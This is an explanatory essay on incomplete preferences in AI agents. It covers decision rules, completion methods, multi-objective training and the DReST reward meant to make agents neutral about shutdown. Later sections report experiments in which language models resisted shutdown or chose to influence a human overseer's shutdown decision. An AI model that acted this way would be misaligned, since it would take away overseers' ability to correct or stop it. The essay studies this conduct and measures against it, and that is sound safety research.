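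Gorno and Rivello look for conditions under which the theorem holds with the weak rule. Their first version assumes fixed preferences and convex menus. It also requires that whenever the agent prefers y to x, either y or some mixture of the two is preferred to x and remains so after small changes to both sides of the comparison. Finitely many continuous utilities meet this requirement if a mixture of two different options is always better than the worse of the two, but utility sets over lotteries don't meet it in general. For example, any mixture of A and A′ still ties with A on sight, so a small change can undo the preference. This version also doesn't cover learned utilities, because the preferences change during training.

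Their second version allows the preferences to change. It considers the largest subsets of the menu in which the agent ranks every pair, and requires each limit of these subsets to be a largest ranked subset under the limiting preferences. Complete preferences always meet this condition, because the whole menu is one such subset. The example of A and A′ fails this condition. During training, the agent cannot rank the two, so each forms a subset of its own. In the limit it can rank them, so the largest ranked subset contains both.

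Gorno and Rivello prove that the condition is also necessary if limits of undominated options are to stay undominated and limits of worst options are to stay worst. Their proof assumes convex menus of lotteries and a limiting preference that is never indifferent between different lotteries. A developer who trains utilities with the weak rule would therefore have to ensure that no incomparability disappears in the limit, which is hard to check without knowing the true utilities.

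A lenient tolerance could remove A by ignoring its tiny apparent advantage in sight. But lenient preferences can form cycles, as they did for treatments X, Y and Z, and a menu that consists of a cycle has no maximal option. This is another reason to prefer the strict rule for learned utilities.

### How large the set becomes

If most options on a menu are maximal, the rule gives an agent little guidance. Suppose there are 100 options, and each utility function in the set assigns them independent random values without ties.

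| Number of utilities | Expected number of maximal options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

The first figure comes from listing the options from best to worst on the first utility. The option in position k is maximal exactly when it has the highest second utility among the first k, which happens with probability 1/k. The expected number of maximal options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With three utilities, the option in position k must be undominated among the first k on the other two. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k options are undominated, so the probability is that sum divided by k. Repeating this step gives the figures for more utilities.

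The number of utilities matters more than the number of options. With two utilities, a menu of 10,000 options would have only about ten maximal ones. This estimate assumes that the utilities are independent, which is a special case. If the utilities mostly agree, fewer options are maximal, and if every gain on one utility requires a loss on another, all of them are. *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2021) points out that leaving the weights open spares a user from choosing them, but that the resulting large set of options may be even more frustrating.

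One remedy is to enlarge the dominance cone. If the patient judges that neither sense matters more than 1.8 times as much as the other, A and B both beat C, although she still cannot rank A against B. *FraPPE* (2025) studies how to find the undominated options from noisy measurements when the designer specifies a cone with flat faces. The usual comparison on each utility separately uses one such cone.

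Another remedy is to show the user only the smallest part of the menu that still contains a best option for every admissible set of weights. Toffano and Wilson (2022) study this part in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*. It is unique if the weights form a convex set and no two options are equivalent under all of them. It then consists of every option that is the only best one for some weights. For the menu of A, B, C and the even lottery, it contains only A and B. The lottery is E-admissible because it ties with A and B at equal weights, but it is never better than both.

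This shortlist suits a user who will eventually settle on weights. A user who does not expect to settle on any may still want to see the lottery, because it offers a balance that neither treatment does.

The problem is much harder when the options are plans with several steps. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny calculate the E-admissible plans in a decision tree, where choices alternate with chance events. In their small example, three of eight plans are E-admissible. But in some trees every plan is, and the number of plans grows in proportion to 2^(2^d), where d is the depth of the tree. This expression exceeds four billion at a depth of five.

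They therefore have the program ask the user questions during the search and stop when the largest possible regret is small enough. They assume the user has a single utility function, which the program does not know. If her preferences are truly incomplete, her answers may not be able to narrow the set to one plan.

### Completing the order

A designer who needs a single recommendation can replace the incomplete preferences with complete ones. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of the utility functions, with positive weights, but the weights then set an arbitrary exchange rate for every trade-off.

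Nishimura and Ok avoid choosing a rate by looking for the complete preference relation closest to the incomplete one. Their measure of closeness compares the maximal options in every possible menu. They prove that a closest complete relation always respects the original preferences, including any indifference. Each complete relation that does so can be scored by counting, for each option, how many options it is at least as good as, including itself, raising 2 to that number, and adding up the results. The relation with the highest score is the closest.

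For the patient's four treatments, where her only preference is for A+ over A, the closest relation makes A+, B and C equally good and places A below all of them. Its total is 16 + 16 + 16 + 2 = 50, while the best alternatives reach 40. An agent using this relation would never choose A from A, B and C, although the patient doesn't rank A below B or C. Without A+ on the list, the closest relation would make A, B and C equally good. So the method lowers A in every menu because of a treatment that may not be available.

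The method ignores the size of differences in utility and does not always give a unique answer. If an agent prefers one option to two others and cannot rank a fourth against any of them, two complete relations tie as the closest to its preferences. When the options form a full rectangular grid and the agent prefers one to another if it is at least as high on both coordinates and higher on one, the method gives a familiar rule, which ranks options by the sum of their coordinates. The older measure, which counts disagreements about pairs, gives almost no guidance. Under that measure, all 12 rankings of the patient's treatments that have no ties and put A+ above A are equally close to her preferences.

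In 2010 Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed a completion for incomplete beliefs. They describe an agent by two preference relations. One is incomplete and follows the unanimity rule over a set of probabilities, and the other is complete and guides the agent's choices. The complete relation must respect the incomplete one. It must also be cautious, so if the incomplete relation does not rank an uncertain option at least as high as one with a known value, the complete relation must rank the known value at least as high. Together with standard axioms, these conditions imply that the agent chooses by maximin over the same set of probabilities.

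The second patient, whose infection may be bacterial or viral, shows the drawback of this caution. The antibiotic cures her with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. She cannot say it is at least as good as a drug with a known 0.31 chance of a cure, so she has to take that drug. She also violates independence. An antiviral that cures only viral infections has a worst case of 0.4, but tossing a coin between it and the antibiotic gives her a 0.5 chance of a cure whichever infection she has, so she ranks the coin toss above both drugs. The method does not apply as neatly to sight and hearing. It requires options that have the same value under every utility function, and the way the designer scales the utilities determines which options those are.

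If an agent first finds the maximal options and then chooses among them using a fixed completion that respects its strict preferences, it behaves as if it had applied the completion to the whole menu. The option that the completion ranks highest in the menu is always maximal, so the first step never removes it. Incompleteness affects what the agent does only if something else settles the choice among maximal options, such as the status quo, a random draw or the user's decision.

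## Training a policy directly by reward

In the designs discussed so far, a network learns utilities and a hand-written rule turns them into choices. A developer can skip both steps and use reward to train a policy that acts as an agent with incomplete preferences would. But ordinary reward training favours policies that act as if their preferences were complete.

### Why one environment cannot reveal incompleteness

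Suppose a policy chooses for the first patient from treatments A, B and D, where D restores sight or hearing with probability 0.50 each. Give sight a weight of w and hearing a weight of 1 − w. Always picking D is optimal for every w between 1/3 and 2/3, always picking A is optimal for every w from 2/3 upwards, and picking randomly between A and D is optimal only for w = 2/3. An observer could therefore explain any of these policies by a fixed exchange rate between sight and hearing.

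The same is true in every environment where an agent can mix policies, for instance by tossing a coin at the start to decide which one to follow. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the K functions in the utility set. The points that mixtures can reach form a convex set. Now take a policy π that no other policy beats on every utility. The points that would beat π on every utility also form a convex set, and no policy reaches any of them, so a flat surface separates the two sets. The direction of that surface gives weights w₁, …, wₖ that are not all zero. None of them is negative, because the points that would beat π include some with arbitrarily high values of any one utility. It follows that

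w₁U₁(π) + … + wₖUₖ(π) ≥ w₁U₁(π′) + … + wₖUₖ(π′) for every available policy π′.

So π maximises a weighted sum of the utilities, as an agent with complete preferences might. If the environment has finitely many states and the agent discounts future rewards, this holds even if the agent can't remember a coin toss, because randomising afresh at every step can achieve the same combinations of expected utilities.

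Testing a policy in two environments can reveal more than testing it in one. If the policy picks at random between A and B in the first environment, its choice fits only w = 1/2. If it also picks at random between A+ and B in the second, that choice fits only w = 5/12. No fixed weight fits both choices, so this is another form of the small-improvement test.

But developers usually train one policy on many environments at once. Suppose each training episode offers one of these two menus, with equal probability. Together the menus form one larger environment, and the result applies to that too. Picking each option half the time gives the patient an average chance of 0.4625 of regaining each sense. Always picking B from the first menu and A+ from the second gives her 0.475 for each, so the random policy is strictly dominated. A training method that finds an undominated policy for the whole mix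 of environments will remove the pattern of choices that reveals incompleteness.

### What a single reward cannot express

The reward in reinforcement learning is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, and a partial order over trajectories. They found tasks of all three kinds that no Markov reward expresses. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

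For example, suppose an agent passes through two states and can take action a₁ or a₂ in each. The designer considers all policies equally acceptable except the one that takes a₂ both times. For the other three to be optimal, a₂ must be as good as a₁ in each state, but then taking a₂ both times is optimal too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains another of their counterexamples. If two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither reaches, every Markov reward gives them the same value, so the designer can't rank one above the other.

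Even when a reward expresses a partial order in this sense, it doesn't give the agent incomplete preferences. The reward has to match only the comparisons that the designer lists, but it assigns every policy a number, so it also ranks or ties all the remaining pairs, as Aumann's single utility does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must rank the others correctly too. They consider rankings that depend on how well each policy does on several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards can. This rules out maximin and lexicographic priorities, except in degenerate cases. The theorem covers only complete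 rankings, so it doesn't address the unanimity rule.

A Markov reward also can't make random choice the only optimal behaviour. The value of a mixture of two actions is a weighted average of their values, so if the mixture is optimal, each action is optimal on its own.

A reward with several components can express more than a single scalar reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. But a developer who trains a policy on several rewards still has to decide how to balance them at each training step.

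### Improving every utility at once

Multiple-gradient descent doesn't require setting the weights in advance. Each step moves the policy only in a direction that improves every objective. The method is usually used to lower several losses, but it can raise several utilities in the same way. Jörg Fliege and Benar Svaiter described the underlying method in 2000, and Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced it under this name in 2012.

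Let g₁, …, gₖ be the gradients of the utilities. The method computes a weighted average

d = α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ,

using the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make d as short as possible. A small step along d then raises every utility at a rate of at least the squared length of d. If some utility rose more slowly than that, moving a little weight to its gradient would make d shorter, which is impossible.

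In effect, the method applies the strict unanimity rule to small changes in the policy, with the current policy as the status quo. It stops when d is zero, because then no direction raises every utility at a positive rate. The policy is then at a stationary point of the sum of the utilities weighted by the α's. For a neural network, that point may be only a local maximum of the sum, or not a maximum at all.

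The weights, and so the exchange rate between the utilities, depend on where training starts. Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y, and each of its two utilities equals minus the squared distance from a peak. The first peak is at (1, 0) and the second is at (−1, 0). If x starts between −1 and 1, the two gradients point in opposite directions along x, and these components cancel in the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Training therefore brings y to 0 and leaves x where it was. A policy that starts at x = 0.5 ends up maximising a weighted sum with a weight of 0.75 on the first utility, while one that starts at x = −0.5 ends up with a weight of 0.25 on it.

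Noise in the gradients can change the result further. Suppose y has reached 0, and each random batch of data shifts the estimate of the first gradient by 3 along x, with up and down equally likely. At x = 0.5 the true gradients along x are 1 and −3. An upward error changes the estimates to 4 and −3, which still conflict, so the policy stays where it is. A downward error changes them to −2 and −3, which are both negative, so the policy moves to a lower x. The errors don't cancel, because only the downward ones move the policy. Small steps bring x towards −0.5, where the first gradient is 3 and a downward error can no longer make it negative. By then the first utility has fallen from −0.25 to −2.25, although the method is meant to improve every utility, and its weight has dropped from 0.75 to 0.25.

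In 2023 Heshan Fernando and colleagues analysed this bias and proposed reducing it by keeping a running estimate of each gradient. Larger batches also reduce it. But even with perfect gradients, the policy does not end up with the incomplete preferences that the set of utility functions represents. Training from many starting points would produce policies with different exchange rates, and each would act as if its preferences were complete.

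### Rewarding random choice

Thornley's method instead rewards the agent for choosing at random between options that it should not rank. In his experiments, an agent collects coins in a small grid. A run normally ends after a fixed number of steps, but the agent can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays a series of runs in the same grid, and the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

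Here i is the number of the current run in the series, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run's length in this series, and k is the number of available lengths. m is the greatest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Thornley and colleagues call this reward DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

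Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects all the coins it can. In the first run, the exponent is 0 and the multiplier is 1. If the agent chooses the same length in the second run, the exponent is 1 − 1/2 and the multiplier is 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.95. If it switches, the exponent is −1/2 and the multiplier is about 1.05.

DReST agents can't tell the runs in a series apart, so they have to use the same probabilities in each. An agent that remembered its first run would switch instead. If a DReST agent chooses the longer run with probability p, it makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is smallest when p is 1/2, so even odds are the only optimum. A random policy can be the only optimum here because the reward depends on earlier runs that the agent can't observe, and so is not Markov within a run.

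Thornley and colleagues measure two properties of a policy. Its usefulness is the average share of available coins it collects, where the available coins are those within reach in a run of the chosen length. Its neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and, with two lengths, 1 if it chooses each half the time. They prove that if a series contains more than one run, every policy that maximises expected DReST reward has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality. The multiplier is always positive, so collecting more coins in a run of a given length always increases the reward. Dividing by m gives the best run of each length the same reward before the multiplier applies, so making the lengths equally likely raises the expected reward.

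The theorem describes exact optima, which training only approaches. The next table applies the formula to a series of 32 runs, again with λ = 0.9, two lengths and an agent that collects every available coin.

| Probability of the favoured length | Neutrality | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 32.7 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 32.2 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 27.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 15.9 |

An agent that never varies its choice loses half the reward, but one with 60–40 odds loses less than 2 percent. Training therefore pushes the agent strongly toward choosing at random but only weakly toward even odds.

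A lower λ strengthens the incentive but can make training unstable. If an agent switches after 31 runs of the same length, the reward in the last run is multiplied by about 5 when λ is 0.9, and by more than 46,000 when λ is 0.5.

### What the trained agents do

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents, whose reward was the value of the coins they collected. They trained and tested all twenty agents in the same grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 400 written versions of the task with five possible answers each. They tested it on 1,000 new prompts with higher coin values.

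| Agent | Neutrality (DReST) | Neutrality (default) | Usefulness (DReST) | Usefulness (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, same grid | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.75 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.77 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Language model, new prompts | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Results on new grids depended on how varied the training grids were. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only 34 distinct grids had a neutrality of 0.52 on new ones. Adding reflected, rotated and shifted copies of the training grids raised this to 0.81. DReST agents were also more useful than default agents on new grids, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting. Having to play each grid many times did not slow learning much for the PPO and A2C agents, but the language model took longer to reach full usefulness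 with DReST than with the default reward.

An average neutrality of 0.75 is hard to interpret because different patterns of choice can produce it. An agent would score about 0.75 if it picked one length 79 percent of the time in every grid, or if it tossed a fair coin in three-quarters of the grids and always chose the same length in the rest. The second agent would have clear preferences about length in a quarter of its environments. The language model's 0.97 is less ambiguous. In one test it pressed the button and took the higher coin 436 times, and left the button alone and took the lower coin 564 times. It never chose any of the three answers that wasted coins. However, the new prompts differed little from the training prompts apart from the coin values. The reasons the model wrote after its answers also don't express any lack of preference. In the published samples, it called pressing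 the button optimal in one answer and not pressing it optimal in another.

To rule out indifference, Thornley and colleagues compare two grids in a version of the small-improvement test. In "One Coin Only", a short run and a long run each offer a coin worth 1. In "Around the Corner", the short run offers a coin worth 1, and the long run offers a choice between coins worth 1 and 2. Agents choose at random between the lengths in both grids, but when they choose the long run in "Around the Corner", they take the coin worth 2. Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, however, so no single agent displayed the whole pattern. DReST would still reward a single agent for the whole pattern, because dividing by m cancels any improvement in the best coin available at one length.

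This pattern is dominated in the same way as the patient's random choices from two menus. Suppose an agent is placed in the two grids equally often and chooses between short and long runs at random in both. Half its runs are short, and half of its long runs yield only the coin worth 1. If it always chose the short run in One Coin Only and the long run in Around the Corner, half its runs would still be short, but every long run would yield the coin worth 2. Training on total coins would favour this change. DReST does not, because each series of runs it scores takes place in a single grid.

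### Whether any randomness is enough

Trained agents don't reach even odds, but Cullen and colleagues claim that the case for DReST holds with any non-trivial amount of randomness. They relied on this claim when choosing their training settings, where they weighted usefulness at 0.7 and neutrality at 0.3.

Thornley and colleagues defend a similar claim with an analogy. Someone who freely decides between two options by tossing a biased coin, then pays to bias it further, acts against her own interests, because she could have picked the option she wanted for free. To test what happens if the developer doesn't know m, they also left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other.

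The claim needs a cut-off, but the argument doesn't provide one. The default agents in the single grid had a neutrality of 0.20, which corresponds to choosing the less favoured length about 3 percent of the time. Thornley and colleagues treat these agents as having a preference, but they don't explain why 3 percent is trivial while 20 percent, say, would not be.

The source of the randomness matters more than the amount. A person who prefers one option but sometimes picks the other by mistake also chooses at random, and she could reasonably pay to make fewer mistakes. Similarly, an agent might choose the longer run 80 percent of the time because it prefers longer runs and its training has left some noise in its choices. The coin analogy doesn't apply to this agent, because it never freely decided to leave the choice to chance. It would be better evidence if the odds stayed the same when one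 option improved. The experiment with unequal coins doesn't test this, because each agent trained with only one pair of values.

### From random choice to accepting shutdown

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues argue that a capable agent trained with DReST would not choose this way. A deployed agent is never certain how long it will run. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, every run length has a positive probability. The two actions are therefore lotteries over the same lengths, and the agent can prefer one to the other.

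They then assume that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between prizes if it lacks a preference between them. Their example is a customer who wins a free ice cream and spins a wheel for the flavour. If she doesn't prefer any flavour to another, she won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. They argue that in almost all cases, resisting leaves the agent worse off at some lengths and better off at none, and otherwise only changes the odds between lengths. If the agent also never picks an option when it prefers another available one, it will always allow shutdown in these cases.

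They give three reasons to expect capable agents not to pay for such changes. Paying seems incompatible with pursuing goals effectively, training would discourage the waste, and an agent that pays has a dominated policy, because it could have changed the odds for free by adjusting its random choices elsewhere. But an agent that chooses at random in both One Coin Only and Around the Corner also has a dominated policy by the same definition. Training that removed all dominated policies would therefore remove the behaviour that DReST is meant to instil.

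Cullen and colleagues tested the language model's behaviour towards shutdown on 100 prompts, in which it could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut it down. Their published example offers these two options:

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't influence the overseer | 21 coins (probability 0.90) | 46 coins (probability 0.10) | 23.5 |
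| Influence the overseer | 8 coins (probability 0.25) | 30 coins (probability 0.75) | 24.5 |

An agent that maximises expected coins would influence the overseer, but an agent of the kind Thornley describes would not, because it gets more coins by not interfering, whether shutdown comes early or late. The default model chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the DReST model 47 percent.

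If the other prompts had the same structure, the intended preference would have produced 0 percent. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the observed 47 percent is consistent with choosing between the two answers at random. It doesn't establish that the model chose at random on each prompt, because fixed answers that depended on the coin values could also add up to 47 percent. DReST had trained the model to divide its answers almost evenly between an early and a late shutdown, and the model may have treated the two options as another choice of this kind. Thornley and colleagues argue that capable agents won't make this mistake.

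The gap between 91 and 47 percent may also overstate the effect of DReST. Cullen and colleagues don't report how the model answered before fine-tuning. The default reward trained the model to pick the higher coin value, and the prompt describes influencing the overseer as the way to maximise expected value, so part of the gap may come from the default training.

The test was demanding because the training prompts involved no uncertainty about outcomes. Cullen and colleagues leave a fuller test in uncertain environments to future work. The result suggests that learning to choose at random between lengths does not by itself teach a model of this size not to give something up to change the odds of each length. A more capable model might make that connection. Developers could also train for this directly by applying DReST to lotteries, as Thornley and colleagues suggest.

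### What neutrality would cost

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a critique from June 2026, argues that agents trained this way would perform much worse, because they do as well as possible in a run of any given length but ignore how their actions affect the length. The paper compares this to refusing to pay taxes because one will be better off not having paid, whether or not one goes to jail. The agent would press the button only half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the extra time that pressing gives it.

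With two lengths, a fully useful agent that chooses between them at random loses at most half the coins, because it still takes the better length half the time. The loss can be greater when outcomes are uncertain and the agent won't give up coins to change the odds. Suppose it will collect 10 coins if shutdown comes early and 1,000 if it comes late, and the probability of late shutdown is 0.1. The agent that Thornley describes would refuse to give up one coin to raise that probability to 0.9, even though doing so would raise its expected total from 109 to 900.

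Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out what an agent loses by choosing a shorter run. Thornley argues in defence that the agent would act like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, and that such an agent can still pursue its goals effectively. How much performance the agent loses depends on how often a task requires it to protect its own running time.

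Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training, and according to the critique, the evidence for that is weak. It discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less in two of them, and a more emphatic instruction did the same for the third. But Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a second line of defence in case agents learn the wrong goals, and such agents may not follow instructions.

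## Whether incomplete preferences last over a sequence of choices

An agent that picks a maximal option from every menu can still do badly over several menus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The standard example for incomplete preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it had at the start. Some researchers conclude that a capable agent, or the process that trains it, will get rid of incomplete preferences.

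### The money pump

The first patient is booked for treatment A+, which restores sight with probability 0.65 and hearing with probability 0.35. Her clinic offers to exchange it for B, which has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. She ranks neither above the other, so she may accept. The clinic then offers to exchange B for A, which has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. She doesn't rank these two either, so she may accept again. She now has A, which is worse than A+ by 0.05 on both utilities.

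If she decides each offer by a coin toss, she ends up with A a quarter of the time, and her average chances are 0.55 for sight and 0.40 for hearing. Ending up with A+ three-quarters of the time and B otherwise would raise those chances to 0.5625 and 0.4125.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. It is non-forcing, because the patient's preferences don't require her to accept either exchange. He concedes that this makes it a poor way to exploit anyone. If she stops at B, the clinic has merely swapped one treatment for another.

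He still thinks the pump counts against incomplete preferences. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly end up with A when one could have kept A+ for free, and that a series of choices is irrational only if one of the choices, or the preferences behind them, is irrational. He places the mistake in the first exchange, because by the second A+ is no longer available, so having given it up is a sunk cost and only the comparison between A and B should matter. He concludes that the patient should refuse B even if she would in fact have kept it.

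Gustafsson adds that this precaution fails in two variations of the problem, including one where every first step carries the same risk. Let B+ be a treatment with chances of 0.35 and 0.65, and suppose the patient must first choose between two later menus, one with A+ and B and the other with A and B+. Whichever she chooses, she could end up with a treatment worse than one on the other menu. He concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. The economist Peter Hammond similarly proved that a rule for behaviour can avoid predictable regret in every decision tree only if the preferences behind it are complete and transitive and satisfy independence.

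The sunk-cost step is the weakest in Gustafsson's argument. The sunk-cost fallacy usually means choosing something worse because of what one has already spent. If the patient refuses A because she gave up A+, she loses nothing by her own standards, since she doesn't prefer A to B. She uses her past only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. Seamus Bradley also defends incomplete preferences in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have them and still choose rationally over time.

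### Completing preferences by contract

A patient who follows the status quo rule gives up what she has only for something she prefers. She therefore never leaves A+ and so avoids the money pump. But if she starts with A and can reach A+ only through B, she refuses B and misses the improvement.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) bases its argument on this loss. In its model, a system is always in one of finitely many states and receives offers to move to others. It accepts an offer exactly when it prefers the new state. The paper's example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping, just as any one function in a utility set can block a change under the unanimity rule. The paper calls preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers one state to another but ranks neither against a third, as with A+, A and B.

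They claim that such a system can gain by committing in advance to extra preferences. With some probability it adds a preference for B over A, and with some other probability it adds a preference for A+ over B. It sets the two probabilities so that it ends up with B exactly as often as before. The only overall effect is that it sometimes gets A+ instead of A.

Suppose the patient starts with A or B with equal probability and receives two offers, each equally likely to be A, B or A+. Under the status quo rule, she switches from A only to A+ and never switches from B. Now suppose she commits to always switching from A to B when offered B, and a single random draw at the start also commits her, with probability 2/3, to switching from B to A+ when offered A+.

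| Final treatment | Status quo rule | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 6% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ | 28% | 44% |

Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function now fits her choices. If she has committed to both exchanges, it ranks B between A and A+. Otherwise, it ranks B equal to A+, and both above A. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, and that an agent free to make any commitment will end up maximising a utility function. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy.

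The gain depends on which offers the system expects. If the patient always started with A, she would never end up with B under the status quo rule, but any commitment to accept B would sometimes leave her with it. She could therefore no longer get A+ more often without also getting B more often. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover trades with zero probability. They also note that the members of a group may disagree about which offers are likely, and that a commitment may have to change as new information arrives.

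They also point out that, oddly, the system plans far ahead when it makes the commitment but looks only one step ahead when it trades. They reply that something else could do the planning, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent. The last possibility makes the argument relevant to training, but it is a conjecture about what gradient descent does.

### Looking ahead and remembering

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the result depends on what he calls the myopic veto rule, under which an agent turns down any trade that at least one of its utility functions ranks as a loss, without considering what might come later. He proposed instead the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule for agents with several probability functions. Under the Caprice Rule, an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series ends with something at least as good according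 to every utility function and better according to at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never settles for an option worse than one it previously turned down or one it knows it could still reach. The table compares the rule with others. In both columns, the patient receives the second offer only if she accepted B.

| Rule | Starts with A+, can swap for B, then A | Starts with A, can swap for B, then A+ |
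|---|---|---|
| Swap freely between unranked options | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Swap only for something preferred | A+ | A |
| Never settle for less than something turned down | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A+ or B | B or A+ |
| Fixed order: A+, then B, then A | A+ | A+ |

Ending with A is a mistake in both columns. Memory alone prevents it in the first, but the second also requires foresight.

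Thornley argues against defenders of completeness that an agent that can see the later trades can follow the Caprice Rule and lose nothing, while one that can't see them never learns that it missed A+ and so has no reason to change its preferences. Someone else could plan for a short-sighted agent, but he argues that even then completing its preferences may not help. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and in half of all cases choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, while in the other half choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. If it picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. If the chance of the A+ case is 0.6 instead, committing the agent to B reduces the probability only to 0.4. Giving it foresight and the Caprice Rule would reduce the probability to zero in either case.

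Wentworth objected that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be able to make. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the patient thinks that B has an even chance of leading to an offer of A+, which she would accept. Choosing B then gives her a 0.475 chance for each sense. She doesn't rank this lottery against A, so keeping A isn't a mistake.

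This answer is correct, but accepting it concedes more than it seems to. In the example with two random offers, the status quo rule is itself a plan, and the plan with the commitment does better on both utilities. A far-sighted agent that followed the Caprice Rule and could draw lots would therefore reject the status quo rule. The argument about weighted sums in the section on training policies shows that any plan it chose would be optimal for some fixed weighting, provided no other plan did better on every utility. The plan with the commitment is optimal for a weight of 5/12 on sight, at which A+ and B tie. Within a single problem whose odds it knows, such an agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Whether they were complete before it chose a plan is still in dispute.

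The agent also has no reason to protect its incomplete preferences. Completing them would not lead it to do anything it currently disprefers, so it is indifferent to completing them. Thornley acknowledged in the same discussion that he had not resolved this problem.

### Petersen's rule and theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that a rule similar to Thornley's protects an agent from dominated plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it could reach. Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong Maximality discards every option that is worse than another, then any remaining option that is exactly as good as a discarded one.

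Under Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available and no other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier. In the money pump, the patient is permitted from the start to exchange A+ for B and keep B. She may not go on to exchange B for A, because she could have kept A+. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because it only selects among plans that her current preferences permit.

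The theorems don't require transitivity. They assume only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its starting point if any step in it is a strict preference. Petersen proves the following:

- If there is no uncertainty, such preferences never force an agent into a sure loss, even if it looks only one step ahead.
- If the agent plans ahead and applies Dynamic Strong Maximality at every step, it finds a plan permissible later exactly when it found it permissible earlier. It therefore never ends up following a dominated plan. Under uncertainty, this requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
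- If the agent reasons backwards from its last choice, the result holds without that requirement.

The results under uncertainty assume that the agent's preferences don't change. None of the theorems limits the size of the decision tree. The theorems are consistent with Gustafsson's reasoning but not with one of his premises, because they let the choice between A and B depend on an option that is no longer available.

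### Whether past choices narrow later ones

Under a choice rule that depends on what an agent has already turned down, every refusal adds to the options the agent may no longer choose, so an agent with a long history might come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. When a commenter raised this concern about the Caprice Rule, Thornley agreed that trammelling could happen, but only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

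For example, suppose the patient has once turned down A+ for B+ and another time turned down B+ for A+. Someone now offers her A, B and C, where C has chances of 0.40 and 0.40. A is worse than A+ and B is worse than B+, and she has turned down both A+ and B+, so on a literal reading of Thornley's policy she must take C. But she doesn't prefer C to A or to B, and C is not E-admissible in this menu. A designer therefore has to decide how far back the memory should go, and whether a choice about one booking should affect a choice about another.

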